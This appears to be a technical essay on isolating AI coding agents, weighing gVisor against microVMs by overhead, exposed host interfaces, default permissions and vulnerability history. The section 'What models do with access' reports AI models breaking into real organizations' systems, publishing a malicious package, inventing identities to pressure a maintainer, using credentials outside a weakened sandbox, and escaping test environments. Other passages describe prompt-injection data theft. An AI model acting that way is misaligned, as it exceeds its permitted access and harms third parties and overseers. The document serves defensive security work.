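*Do more with less* (Williams and Linde, 2026) found that one Google machine with 48 virtual processors could run 61 agents in microVMs or 88 in gVisor before health checks began to fail regularly. By GKE's listed figures, the overhead of 61 microVMs would take up about 15 of the 48 processors. Williams and Linde were promoting Google's gVisor service, but Agent Sandbox reports an even wider gap for pods running Chromium on a smaller machine that used a fast disk as extra memory. That machine held 160 pods under gVisor, 50 under Kata with Cloud Hypervisor and 20 under Kata with QEMU.

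Start time matters less if the operator starts virtual machines in advance. AWS keeps a pool of them for Lambda and sizes it by multiplying the number of new machines needed per second by the time each takes to start. If Lambda needs eight new machines a second and each starts in 125 milliseconds, one spare is enough on average. If each takes one to two seconds to start, as on GKE, the same demand requires 8 to 16 spares.

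GKE's microVMs start more slowly than Firecracker's partly because of nested virtualization, which means running one virtual machine inside another. A cloud customer's machine is usually a virtual machine already. Each VM exit from the inner guest goes first to the cloud provider's hypervisor, the software that runs the outer machine, and then to the customer's KVM, which adds work to every exit. AWS runs Lambda's microVMs on physical machines. Kata Containers requires either nested virtualization or a physical machine, but gVisor's default platform requires neither.

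On GKE, an agent that needs a GPU can run in gVisor but not in a microVM, and gVisor is exposed to flaws in NVIDIA's driver. Kata can provide GPUs elsewhere, but Kata Containers' *Hypervisors* lists GPU support only with QEMU, which Kata's developers rate lowest for isolation among their main VMM options.

A microVM suits privileged containers better than gVisor does. These containers have nearly all of root's powers, which some development tools need, for instance to start their own containers. In a microVM, those powers apply only to the guest. GKE doesn't support privileged containers under gVisor, although gVisor itself can grant a container every Linux capability.

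Someone who switches from gVisor to microVMs on GKE also has to check the network rules. Pods under gVisor cannot reach the cluster's metadata service, which holds information about the machine and project. Google considers microVMs the stronger sandbox, but pods in them can reach this service unless the operator adds a rule to block it.

### gVisor's reply

The gVisor developers object to ranking sandboxes by whether they use virtualization hardware. They note that gVisor's KVM platform uses the same hardware, and they argue that a virtual machine's security depends on the host code that the guest can reach.

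Some of that code is in the host kernel. KVM can emulate the interrupt controller, the device that tells a processor when something needs attention. The vhost feature moves network or disk processing from the VMM into the kernel for speed. The gVisor developers argue that such code can be more complex than a simple system call, and that a flaw in it is just as dangerous. QEMU's developers also describe emulated devices as an attack surface. A VMM may also use many different host system calls. Agache and colleagues cite a count of up to 270 for QEMU, more than any other Ubuntu package in the same study.

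The gVisor developers add that VMMs often run without a sandbox of their own. That criticism is fair for many virtual machines, but not for Firecracker with its jailer. The objection about the host kernel does apply to Firecracker, because a guest can reach parts of KVM without going through the jailed process. KVM has about 120,000 lines of code, more than twice as many as Firecracker.

Firecracker and gVisor are also hard to rank on protection against hardware attacks. AWS wanted Firecracker to protect customers from programs that infer secrets through shared processor hardware, and it publishes a list of host settings for this purpose. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* found that Firecracker adds no defenses against these attacks and relies entirely on the Linux kernels and processor updates. gVisor also relies on the host for this protection.

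### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of hardware virtual machines and supporters of gVisor agree that agent code should not call the host kernel directly, and both groups expect their own software to have bugs. They disagree about whether an exploitable flaw is less likely in a virtual machine's small, hardware-backed interface or in gVisor's memory-safe reimplementation of Linux.

An attacker who controls a microVM's guest kernel can look for a flaw in the VMM or in KVM. If the attacker exploits a flaw in Firecracker, the jailer still confines them. KVM is part of the host kernel, so a flaw there may be enough by itself to let the attacker escape. gVisor with Systrap does not use KVM, and an attacker who takes over the Sentry still has to get past its seccomp filter and the other limits on its process. But the Sentry has a far larger attack surface, which grows whenever the developers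 add a Linux feature.

Programming language alone does not settle the choice between a hardware virtual machine and gVisor. Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and the Sentry are all written in languages that prevent most memory errors, while KVM is written in C. Even so, public vulnerability databases list two serious flaws in Cloud Hypervisor from 2026, a memory error in NVD's *CVE-2026-45782* and a way for a guest to read host files in OSV's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026).

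The microVM argument is most convincing for Firecracker, which has a small interface and a sandboxed VMM. It is weaker for a virtual machine with shared folders, more devices and in-kernel shortcuts. Google doesn't say which of these differences it considered in its ranking. Perot and Chen's claim that gVisor is "empirically-equivalent" depends on how often each kind of sandbox has failed in practice.

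## The case that permitted actions are the larger risk

Supporters of gVisor and supporters of virtual machines mainly worry about code that attacks a kernel. Some security engineers think an operator is more likely to lose data through actions the sandbox permits. An agent needs files, credentials and often a network connection to do its job, and a script can misuse all of these without breaking out of the sandbox. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, compared 14 sandboxes for coding agents and concluded that isolation protects the host from the sandbox but does not protect what the operator has put inside. They write that a microVM with Amazon cloud credentials mounted in it is not meaningfully more secure than a container with the same credentials. They work for a security vendor, Pillar Security, and they argue from how the products are designed,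 without counting how often each kind of harm occurs.

gVisor's developers accept the premise. gVisor allows a sandboxed application to do "most things a standard container can do", such as writing to the container's files and making network connections. The developers add that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture".

The remaining exposure depends on whether an operation is permitted, virtualized or refused. A permitted operation affects something outside the sandbox that the operator has made available. A virtualized operation succeeds but changes only the sandbox's own version of a resource. A refused operation fails. Unless stated otherwise, the defaults below are runsc's when Docker or another container manager starts it.

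### Files

A mount gives sandboxed code its most direct access to the operator's data. Docker mounts directories with write access unless the operator asks for read-only. gVisor then lets the script read, change and delete the files there, subject to ordinary file permissions. The gVisor security policy does not count writes to mounted directories as data exfiltration.

A script makes the same system call to delete a file wherever the file is, but the effect depends on the location. If the script deletes something from the container's root filesystem, the change goes into a temporary layer that disappears with the container. If a badly written cleanup command deletes the mounted project folder, the files are deleted from the host too.

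A read-only mount prevents this. Operators can also extend the temporary layer to every mount with --overlay2=all:memory, according to the gVisor project. The script can then edit and delete files without changing the host's copies. But the report the agent was supposed to deliver disappears too, so the operator needs another way to get results out. For data that never changes, gVisor supports EROFS, a read-only filesystem packed into a single image file. The Sentry maps this file into its own memory and reads it without making file calls to the host.

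None of these settings protects secrets, because a script that can read an API key can copy it. Cohen and Fogel give the example of Cursor, a code editor whose agent could write only to its workspace but could read the whole disk, including files with credentials. They advise security teams to ask whether a sandbox restricts reading or only writing. Keeping a secret out of the sandbox is the reliable way to protect it from the script.

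A writable mount can also let the script cause harm outside the sandbox. If the script alters a build file in the project folder and a developer later runs the build on a laptop, the altered code runs with the developer's permissions, even though gVisor has worked as intended. Someone has to review the agent's changes before anything outside the sandbox executes them.

### Processes, root and kernel settings

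A process that the script starts exists only in the Sentry's records, but it still uses the host's processor and memory. Google Cloud therefore recommends resource limits on every sandboxed container, so that a faulty script cannot use up resources the rest of the machine needs. With the ignore-cgroups setting on, runsc skips the host mechanism that enforces these limits, so an operator who relies on them should check that it is off.

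Root access is less dangerous under gVisor than its name suggests. Nguyen (2025), an engineer at Modal, wanted to let customers run Docker inside gVisor, which requires the very broad capability CAP_SYS_ADMIN. In *Giving a sandbox CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, Nguyen asked gVisor's developers whether granting it would endanger the host. Perot replied that, like any other capability granted inside a sandbox, it applies only to the Sentry. A sandboxed program can mount a new filesystem, but this changes only the directory tree inside the sandbox. The host's mounts cannot change, because the gVisor process has no permission to change them. Operators can confirm this by comparing the capabilities of process 1 inside the sandbox, which grow with each grant, with those of the runsc process on the host, which stay the same.

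gVisor treats the system time, other kernel settings and filesystem attributes in the same way. A program with the right capability can change the sandbox's version, and a program without it gets an error. The gVisor instructions for running Docker in a sandbox go as far as granting every capability. Docker can then start privileged containers inside, still without any privileges on the host.

Root does matter to whatever else is in the same sandbox, because it can read every file and control every process there. gVisor's developers generally do not consider a flaw critical if it only lets an ordinary sandboxed user become root, and by default they give it no CVE. An operator who runs the agent's control software beside the script and hides its credentials under a different user account is therefore relying on a boundary that gVisor's developers treat as secondary. Keeping the control software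 in another sandbox is safer.

### Network connections and local services

By default, the script can connect to any address the container's network can reach. gVisor's *Networking Guide* describes the aim as a strong isolation boundary "without restricting application behavior". The Sentry isolates the script from Linux's socket code, but it does not check whether the script should connect to a given address.

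A network policy, a set of rules outside the sandbox, controls which addresses the container may contact. gVisor's developers say the sandbox cannot alter these rules. The strictest setting, `--network=none`, leaves only the loopback device, an internal connection between programs on the same machine.

Data can still leave a sandbox that has no network access, because the script's output normally goes back to the agent, which sends it to the model. Cohen and Fogel count anything a script prints as data that can leave. If the agent has network access through another tool, an injected instruction could make it send the data out through that tool.

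gVisor can also limit how fast data leaves. The example in gVisor's *Networking* allows 12.5 million bytes a second, with an initial burst of about a million. At that rate a script would need more than 13 minutes to copy a 10-gigabyte database, which may be long enough for someone to notice. A 50-character API key would fit into the initial burst about 20,000 times, so the limit does nothing to protect it.

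An experimental option sends the sandbox's packets to an external proxy program, which does all the filtering. Only traffic on the main network interface goes through the proxy. If the operator adds a second interface to the sandbox, its traffic bypasses the filter.

Many development databases accept connections only through the machine's loopback address and have weak passwords or none. gVisor gives the sandbox its own loopback device, so the script cannot reach such a database on the host. With host networking, the sandbox shares the host's loopback, so the script can reach the database as well as Linux's network stack.

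The script may still reach services that listen on the host's other addresses or on nearby machines. Google Cloud says that databases, APIs, other containers and storage drivers are outside the sandbox and need their own protection. Storage drivers need particular care because they may have privileged access to the host, and a flaw in one can compromise the whole machine.

Some services listen on a socket file or a named pipe instead of a network address. gVisor's *package config* lists separate runsc settings for these, host-uds and host-fifo. Operators should leave both off unless a task needs them.

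### Raw sockets and the metadata address

A raw socket lets a program build its own network packets. Diagnostic tools such as ping need this, so Docker gives containers the necessary capability, CAP_NET_RAW, by default. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) describes a Linux bug that a program with this capability could use to escape an ordinary container. gVisor supports raw sockets but had never implemented the feature that contained the bug.

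runsc removes CAP_NET_RAW unless the operator passes the flag --net-raw. Running Docker inside gVisor requires this flag, and since Docker version 28 it also requires one that lets sandboxed code craft arbitrary packets. A coding agent that builds container images is a plausible reason to turn both on. The host kernel's code stays out of reach, but other machines on the same network are more exposed.

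Cloud machines can look up information about themselves at the address 169.254.169.254. This metadata service provides details such as names and locations, and often temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account. gVisor's networking documentation doesn't describe any special treatment of the address, so on an ordinary cloud machine the operator has to block it with network rules.

GKE prevents pods running under gVisor from accessing the underlying machine's metadata. These pods can use Google Cloud services only if the operator gives them an identity with suitable roles through Workload Identity Federation. Google Cloud still recommends blocking the metadata server's address when this feature is on, because a malicious program could otherwise learn the project's ID and the machine's name and zone.

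### Defaults and the settings that narrow them

| Operation | Default under gVisor | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in a mount | Permitted | Leave the file out of the mount |
| Write or delete in a mount | Permitted, and changes the host's files | Read-only mount, or a temporary layer over all mounts |
| Write or delete elsewhere in the container | Virtualized | Read-only root filesystem, or a size limit on the temporary layer |
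| Read host files outside the container's configuration | Refused | Already closed |
| Start processes | Virtualized, but uses the host's processor and memory | Resource limits |
| Act as root | Virtualized | Run as an ordinary user and drop capabilities |
| Attach filesystems or change kernel settings | Virtualized with the right capability, otherwise refused | Drop capabilities |
| Connect to outside servers | Permitted | No network, or a network policy |
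| Connect to the loopback address | Virtualized | Keep host networking off |
| Connect to other services on the host or nearby machines | Permitted wherever the network allows it | Network policy, and passwords on the services |
| Use a host socket file, such as Docker's | Refused | Keep host-uds off and leave the socket out of mounts |
| Open a raw socket | Refused | Keep --net-raw off |
| Reach the cloud metadata address | Depends on the cloud platform's network rules | Network policy that blocks 169.254.169.254 |

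The operations that can do the most damage to data are mostly permitted, because they also make an agent useful. gVisor places its tightest restrictions on operations that a coding agent seldom needs.

In the running example, gVisor permits the script to read the API key, write the report and upload it, and it virtualizes the child process and the deletion. Every step succeeds whether or not the report contains the stolen key, and the isolation works correctly in both cases.

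An operator could tighten several of these permissions without breaking the task. The script needs to write in only one folder, so the rest of the project could be read-only. It needs to contact only one server, so a network policy could block all others. The key could be limited to uploading reports. These changes would stop the script from sending the key to a stranger's server or deleting the source code, but it could still put the key into a report that other people can read.

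### Red Hat's two attacks

In July 2026, Red Hat ran the same agent in a Kata virtual machine, in NVIDIA's OpenShell, and in both together to compare a kernel boundary with a limit on access. OpenShell sends all outbound traffic through a proxy, which in this test allowed connections only to the server running the model.

The data theft was based on a prompt injection hidden in a proposed code change. The injection instructed the agent to send its environment variables, which often include API keys, to another server. Red Hat's engineer assumed that an injection would sometimes succeed, and so ran the resulting command directly in each pod instead of asking the model to follow the instruction.

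The other attack used the Copy Fail kernel bug. The engineer tried to alter the cached copy of a harmless text file, then started a new container from the same image on the same machine to see whether the change had spread.

| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft over the network | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Kernel exploit | Blocked | Spread to another container | Blocked |

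Red Hat promotes using its own Kata-based product with OpenShell, so it benefits commercially from a result in which only the combination passes. It also matched one attack to each product's specialty. Because the engineer didn't use a model, the test doesn't measure how often an agent would obey such an instruction. Red Hat did publish its scripts, so others can repeat the work.

The result still shows that a strong kernel boundary offers no protection against data theft, contrary to a common belief. In the pod isolated only by a virtual machine, one ordinary web request sent every environment variable to the attacker's server. gVisor permits outbound connections by default, so it would almost certainly have allowed the same request.

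OpenShell succeeded in an easy case, where the agent needed to contact only one server. Real coding agents also download packages and exchange code with sites such as GitHub, and each permitted destination is another possible way out.

An October 2025 case shows how permitted actions can leak data. Anthropic's Claude could run code in a sandbox that was allowed to contact only approved sites, including Anthropic's API. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a prompt injection to make Claude upload a user's private data to that API with Rehberger's own API key. This sent the data, up to 30 megabytes per file, to his account. Because the API was on the approved list, the attack did not need to break out of the sandbox. Rehberger recommended limiting the connection to the user's own account,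 which a list of approved addresses cannot enforce.

### What models do with access

These examples depend on an attacker or a carelessly written script. The model itself may also use access nobody meant it to have, if that helps it finish a task.

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed old security tests in which its models had tried to break into simulated computer networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test*.

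The models therefore did not need to defeat a sandbox. They got into the organizations' systems by basic means such as weak passwords. In one case Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate among runs with an open connection may be higher.

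Mythos 5 did something similar in a UK AI Security Institute test that month. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed. GitHub lets anyone propose changes to a public project, so a network policy that allows GitHub would not necessarily have prevented this.

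In both sets of tests, the models ran without the public versions' safeguards, and their task was to attack something. Such behavior should be far less common in ordinary coding work. The incidents still matter to operators because they show what a capable model can do with only an open connection.

Anthropic has also measured how models behave when the way out is a weakness in the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

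| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The rate varied more than twelvefold between models. Even so, 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is about 56 cases, so an operator who runs thousands of tasks cannot rely on the model's behavior alone. The newer models may also behave better in tests than in use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models, which makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

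These percentages measure how often a model took a way out that the testers had left open. They are not evidence of gVisor's strength, because Help Net Security does not name the sandbox technology and Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. A model that escaped 39% of the time in this test might never escape a sound sandbox. The figures also do not give an escape rate for normal work, where tasks can usually be finished without leaving the sandbox.

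### Why the kernel boundary still matters

The main objection to this view is that limits on access work only while the kernel boundary holds. The host kernel enforces read-only mounts and many network rules. A script that takes control of that kernel can ignore them and steal other customers' credentials.

The software that enforces the limits may be vulnerable too. In one of Red Hat's pods, OpenShell's proxy ran on the same kernel as the agent. Red Hat points out that an attacker with a kernel exploit might be able to corrupt the proxy. Red Hat's engineer did not attempt this, but the kernel exploit succeeded with all of OpenShell's protections switched on.

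AI models have already broken through sandbox boundaries. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

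Limits on access and a separate kernel therefore complement each other. Most supporters of either would agree, though they may disagree about which deserves more of an operator's effort. Permitted actions probably cause harm more often than escapes, since they require no rare flaw and every useful agent has some access to misuse. But an escape can do more damage at once. Cohen and Fogel suggest that operators ask whether a failure would expose one customer's data or everyone's.

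Google's test machine ran 88 agents under gVisor. Suppose each agent works for a different customer and can access only that customer's data. An escape could then expose all 88 customers, while misuse of permitted access would expose one. By this rough calculation, misuse would have to be 88 times as frequent as escape to cause the same expected loss.

The balance of risks is different for a company that runs its own agents on its own machines. If the agents all hold credentials for the same production database, misuse of a single credential can do nearly as much harm as a sandbox escape. Such a company would gain more from narrower credentials and a strict network policy than from replacing gVisor with a microVM.

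## How much of the host each sandbox exposes, and how often sandboxes have failed

Operators who need a strong kernel boundary still have to choose between gVisor and a microVM. Measurements of what each sandbox exposes and the public record of flaws can help, since the design arguments are inconclusive.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured five products that run code for AI agents:

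| Product | Isolation software | Class |
|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM |
| e2b | Firecracker | MicroVM |
| microsandbox | libkrun, a library for lightweight virtual machines | MicroVM |
| gVisor | runsc | User-space kernel |
| daytona | runc | Container |

Each product ran with its default settings on the same physical server and the same version of Linux. The threat model covers a single organization that runs hostile code on its own machines. It excludes attacks by one customer on another, attacks through processor timing, and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes.

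They took six measures:

- exposure of the host kernel
- information about the host that leaks into the sandbox
- Linux protections that the operator can add
- published vulnerabilities
- delay before fixes reach operators
- fuzzing, which means automated testing with random or malformed input.

They did not combine these into an overall ranking, because operators weigh them differently. They also did not try to break out of any product, so the results describe an attacker's opportunities but don't show that any attack works.

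### Calls to the host kernel

Every sandbox has at least one process that makes system calls on the host, such as gVisor's Sentry or Firecracker's VMM. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted how many calls the seccomp filter on that process allows. They also traced the calls it made while sandboxed code ran two jobs 100 times each. The light job ran the echo command, and the heavy one loaded two Python data libraries.

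| Product | Calls the filter allows | Different calls seen, light job | Different calls seen, heavy job | Total calls, heavy job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | Unknown | 5 | 8 | 2,658 |
| e2b (Firecracker) | 55 | 13 | 13 | 16,658 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | No filter | 22 | 25 | 15,834 |
| gVisor | 84 | 33 | 41 | 1,300,859 |
| daytona (runc) | No filter | 57 | 62 | 908,163 |

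(Cloud Hypervisor has a filter on 32 of its 33 threads, but the researchers could not read how many calls it allows.)

Firecracker's filter allows fewer kinds of host system call than gVisor's, and Firecracker also uses fewer in practice. Both filters seem to allow more kinds of call now than they did in counts from 2019 and 2020, although those counts may have used different methods.

The totals in the last column are almost useless as a measure of security, because repeating the same call, such as one that puts a thread to sleep, exposes no more kernel code than making it once. The totals also leave out most of a program's calls in a microVM, where the guest kernel handles them and a tracer on the host never records them. Under gVisor and runc, the program's activity produces calls in the process that the researchers traced. gVisor made more host calls than runc did, although runc gives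 a program far more direct access to the host.

The number of different calls is a fairer comparison, but it counts only the calls that two harmless jobs needed. An attacker who took over the Sentry or the VMM could make any call the filter allows, so the filter shows the worst case better.

The filter counts weight every system call equally. Firecracker's 55 calls include device-control requests to KVM, which is a large body of kernel code, and gVisor's 84 include the file-opening calls that directfs needs. I would not conclude much from the difference between 55 and 84 without looking at what each call reaches.

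### Devices and risky kernel features

Programs reach hardware drivers through device files in the /dev directory. Sandboxed code could see 15 entries there in gVisor, 116 in microsandbox, 128 in e2b, 170 in arrakis and 268 in daytona. gVisor's Sentry omits nearly all the device files that ordinary programs don't need.

The researchers also sent ten standard requests to the devices. All three microVM products recognized nine of them, and gVisor and daytona recognized three. Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that a hostile guest can reach the host's drivers. This is doubtful because the guest kernel's own drivers normally answer such requests in a microVM, and the host receives only the requests those drivers send to the virtual hardware. The device counts show how much the Sentry omits, but they are a poor measure of what a microVM exposes.

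Another test covered 14 kernel features that attackers have used in past break-ins, such as io_uring, a fast interface for input and output. A probe inside each sandbox checked which ones responded:

| Product | Risky features reachable, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| gVisor | 5 |
| e2b (Firecracker) | 7 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 11 |
| daytona (runc) | 11 |
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 |

A feature counts as reachable if some kernel code handles the request, but to exploit it an attacker also needs an unfixed bug in that code. Daytona and microsandbox each have 11 reachable features, but daytona's are more dangerous because the host kernel handles the requests, so a bug there threatens the host directly. Under microsandbox the guest kernel usually handles them, and an attacker who exploits it controls only the guest. The five features reachable under gVisor are the Sentry's own versions.

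daytona's score also reflects one product's choices more than runc's design. Its source code starts every container in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the default seccomp filter and several other protections. An ordinary Docker container keeps that filter. The filter is a loose one, with 361 calls allowed unconditionally in the version the researchers checked, but a normally configured runc container should still do better than daytona did.

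arrakis scored worst partly because its guests can use /dev/kvm, the device for starting virtual machines. The researchers confirmed that a live KVM interface responds there, but stopped short of starting a machine. Few coding agents need to run a virtual machine inside their sandbox, and this default proved unfortunate a few weeks later, when a flaw in KVM became public.

### Leaks and extra protections

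Sandboxed code can learn about the host just by reading system files. In 28 checks, e2b and microsandbox revealed nothing that identified the host. arrakis revealed the processor model, and gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the product name in its firmware, which on a cloud machine can identify the provider. daytona leaked ten items, including disk serial numbers that would let code recognize the same machine later.

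The leak in arrakis comes from a setting that the operator can change. gVisor's developers would have to extend the Sentry to close theirs, and most of daytona's leaks come from sharing the host kernel. None of these leaks gives an attacker control of anything.

The researchers also checked whether operators could add seven standard Linux protections around the host-side process. They could not test one of them, SELinux, because the server used AppArmor instead. gVisor had four in place by default, more than any other product. The counts are not comparable, though, because gVisor depends on these protections for its isolation, while a microVM uses them as a backup to the hardware boundary.

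The list of protections each product rules out is more useful to operators. The microVM products ruled out none, daytona ruled out five, and gVisor ruled out AppArmor, which limits what a program may access. If an operator sets an AppArmor profile through Docker, runsc discards it without warning, so the profile does not confine the Sentry.

### Flaws in runc and the shared kernel

The public record contains serious flaws in every layer, but not all of them threatened gVisor sandboxes:

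| Flaw | Component | What the attacker needs | Was a gVisor sandbox exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881 | runc | Control of a container's mounts | Probably not, except during image builds |
| CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) | Linux kernel | Ordinary code in a container | No |
| CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) | KVM | Root in a guest, with nested virtualization | Not with Systrap; unclear with the KVM platform |
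| CVE-2026-44210 | Kata Containers | Permission to create pods | No |
| Five flaws of June 2026 | containerd | Mostly permission to create pods | Yes |
| CVE-2025-2713 | gVisor | Ordinary code in the sandbox | Yes, but only inside the sandbox |
| CVE-2023-7258 | gVisor | Root in the sandbox, with permission to mount | Yes, but only to a crash of the sandbox |

The three runc flaws became public in November 2025. Aleksa Sarai of SUSE and several other researchers found that the flaws could lead to "full container breakouts", according to SecurityWeek's *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers*. runc's developers have released patches. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that all three bypass runc's limits on writing to files in /proc, through which the kernel exposes some of its settings. The attacker has to start a container with custom mounts,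 so a script inside a container that someone else configured normally can't exploit the flaws.

gVisor starts containers with runsc, so they do not run runc's faulty code. That is good evidence but not proof of safety, since an earlier mount race in runc had a counterpart in runsc. Image builds are a more practical concern. The runc flaws can also be triggered by mount options in a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building an image, and Docker ordinarily uses runc for builds. An agent that writes its own Dockerfile may therefore have had access to the flaws on a host that ran all finished containers under gVisor.

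Copy Fail was easier to exploit because ordinary code in a default container could do it. The bug had been in Linux since about 2017, and Docker notes that most distributions had no fix ready when researchers disclosed it. The exploit starts with a socket for the kernel's encryption functions. The Sentry does not pass requests for such sockets to the host, and Google found that pods under gVisor were not affected. Srnka (2026) reported the same for e2b's Firecracker microVMs in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*.

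More kernel bugs soon followed. Between April 28 and May 14, 2026, six of Google Cloud's *GKE* security bulletins covered seven kernel flaws, including Copy Fail, that could give code in a container higher privileges on the host. All six list gVisor pods as unaffected. This is strong practical evidence that gVisor protects the host kernel as intended, because its developers could not have prepared for these particular bugs. However, Google was assessing its own product, and a microVM's separate kernel should have blocked most of the same attacks.

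### Flaws in KVM and Kata Containers

A microVM's boundary depends on KVM, and one serious KVM flaw dates back 16 years, according to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*. Hyunwoo Kim disclosed the flaw, called Januscape, on July 6, 2026. The KVM code that manages guest memory could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) describes Januscape as a flaw in nested virtualization on Intel and AMD processors.

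An attacker with root inside a guest could crash the host and every other virtual machine on it. Kim published a demonstration of the crash. eSecurity Planet's *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* reports that Kim also has an exploit that runs code on the host but is withholding it. Google paid $250,000 for the discovery, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). UW–Madison knew of no real attacks when it issued its warning.

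VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* groups Januscape with two other KVM escapes, ITScape and Zapscape, and Google Cloud lists CVE-2026-64561 as a KVM flaw that could lead to an escape.

gVisor's default platform, Systrap, does not use KVM, so code in such a sandbox had no route to the bug. The KVM platform is harder to judge, and there appears to be no public statement from gVisor's developers about it. Root inside a gVisor sandbox is not the same as root in a guest, because the sandboxed program stays in ring 3 while the Sentry occupies ring 0. An attacker would probably have to take over the Sentry first. The attacker would then control a host process with access to KVM, and Harvester (2026), an open-source system for managing virtual machines, warns that on some hosts an unprivileged local user with such access can crash the machine. An operator who uses gVisor's KVM platform should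 patch the host as if the flaw applied.

The usual workaround is to turn off nested virtualization, which is harder for cloud providers because customers who run microVMs on rented virtual machines depend on it. By default, arrakis gives guests a live KVM interface, so its hosts appear to have met the main condition for the attack.

The two published Kata flaws involve the software that shares host folders with a guest. In CVE-2026-44210, Kata's default configuration let anyone who could create pods pass unsafe options to that software and expose the host's whole filesystem, according to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database. A script inside a pod normally isn't allowed to create pods. CVE-2026-47243 is more worrying for agent code because root in the guest was enough to gain root on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) rates it 9.2 out of 10 and places it in runtime-rs, one of Kata's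 runtimes. Version 3.31.0 fixed both flaws.

gVisor does not use Kata's folder-sharing software, so neither flaw affected it. The pair supports the argument that shared folders weaken a microVM's boundary. Firecracker, which has no shared folders, still had two serious flaws of its own in 2026. One was a memory error in a virtual device, and the other could let an attacker overwrite host files through the jailer. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published exploit that used either to take full control of a host.

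### Flaws in the container manager

The clearest recent case of gVisor failing to protect a host involved containerd, the program that prepares containers on GKE and then calls runsc. In June 2026, Google disclosed five flaws in containerd, the worst of which could let an attacker run commands on the host. Google Cloud states that gVisor "does not protect against host compromise" through these flaws, because containerd processes the dangerous settings before gVisor starts.

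To exploit the critical flaws, an attacker needed permission to create pods. An agent's script should not have that permission, and Agent Sandbox's optional policy withholds the Kubernetes token that a script could use to request a pod. But a platform that creates pods from images or settings that users supply may in effect give them the same permission. A microVM would probably not have helped, because Kata also relies on a container manager.

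### gVisor's own flaws

OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) describes a flaw in which a program briefly ran with powers similar to root's, which let ordinary users read restricted files. OSV rates its severity 7.8 out of 10, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify it as a flaw within the sandbox that did not reach the host. It matters to an operator who keeps secrets from the agent by storing them under another user account in the same sandbox.

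CVE-2023-7258 was a counting error in the Sentry's record of mounts. According to releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor*, an attacker with root in the sandbox and permission to mount volumes could use it to crash the sandbox. Two other flaws, from 2024, came from weak random numbers in the Sentry's network code and leaked information such as the machine's local address.

People can easily mistake such flaws for escapes. For example, justi.cz (2018) demonstrated that an ordinary program under gVisor could read and change the memory of programs running as root. This gave no access to the host, according to a note later added to the post.

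Andronchik and Lokhmakov count one escape in gVisor's history, CVE-2018-16359. The Sentry's filter allowed a system call that renames files, and the Sentry was not yet confined to an empty directory, so it could rename files on the host. Vulners' *gVisor Sentry Invalid Access Vulnerability* describes only what the Sentry could do, which suggests that an attacker would still have had to take over the Sentry first. If so, the flaw was not a complete escape by itself, because it removed only one of gVisor's two layers.

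As of December 2026, there appears to be no later public case of code breaking out of gVisor through the Sentry. Attackers have had other ways to reach a host that runs gVisor, including the containerd flaws and the image flaw with GPU support on the gVisor developers' own list.

### What a short list of flaws can mean

For the two years to May 20, 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared the number of published flaws in each project with its public fuzzing. Their "escape" category includes flaws that could lead to an escape even if nobody has published a working exploit.

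| Software | Published flaws | Escape category | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 18 test programs, compiled but not run |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuous, with a public dashboard |
| runc | 4 | 4 | Two narrow tests |

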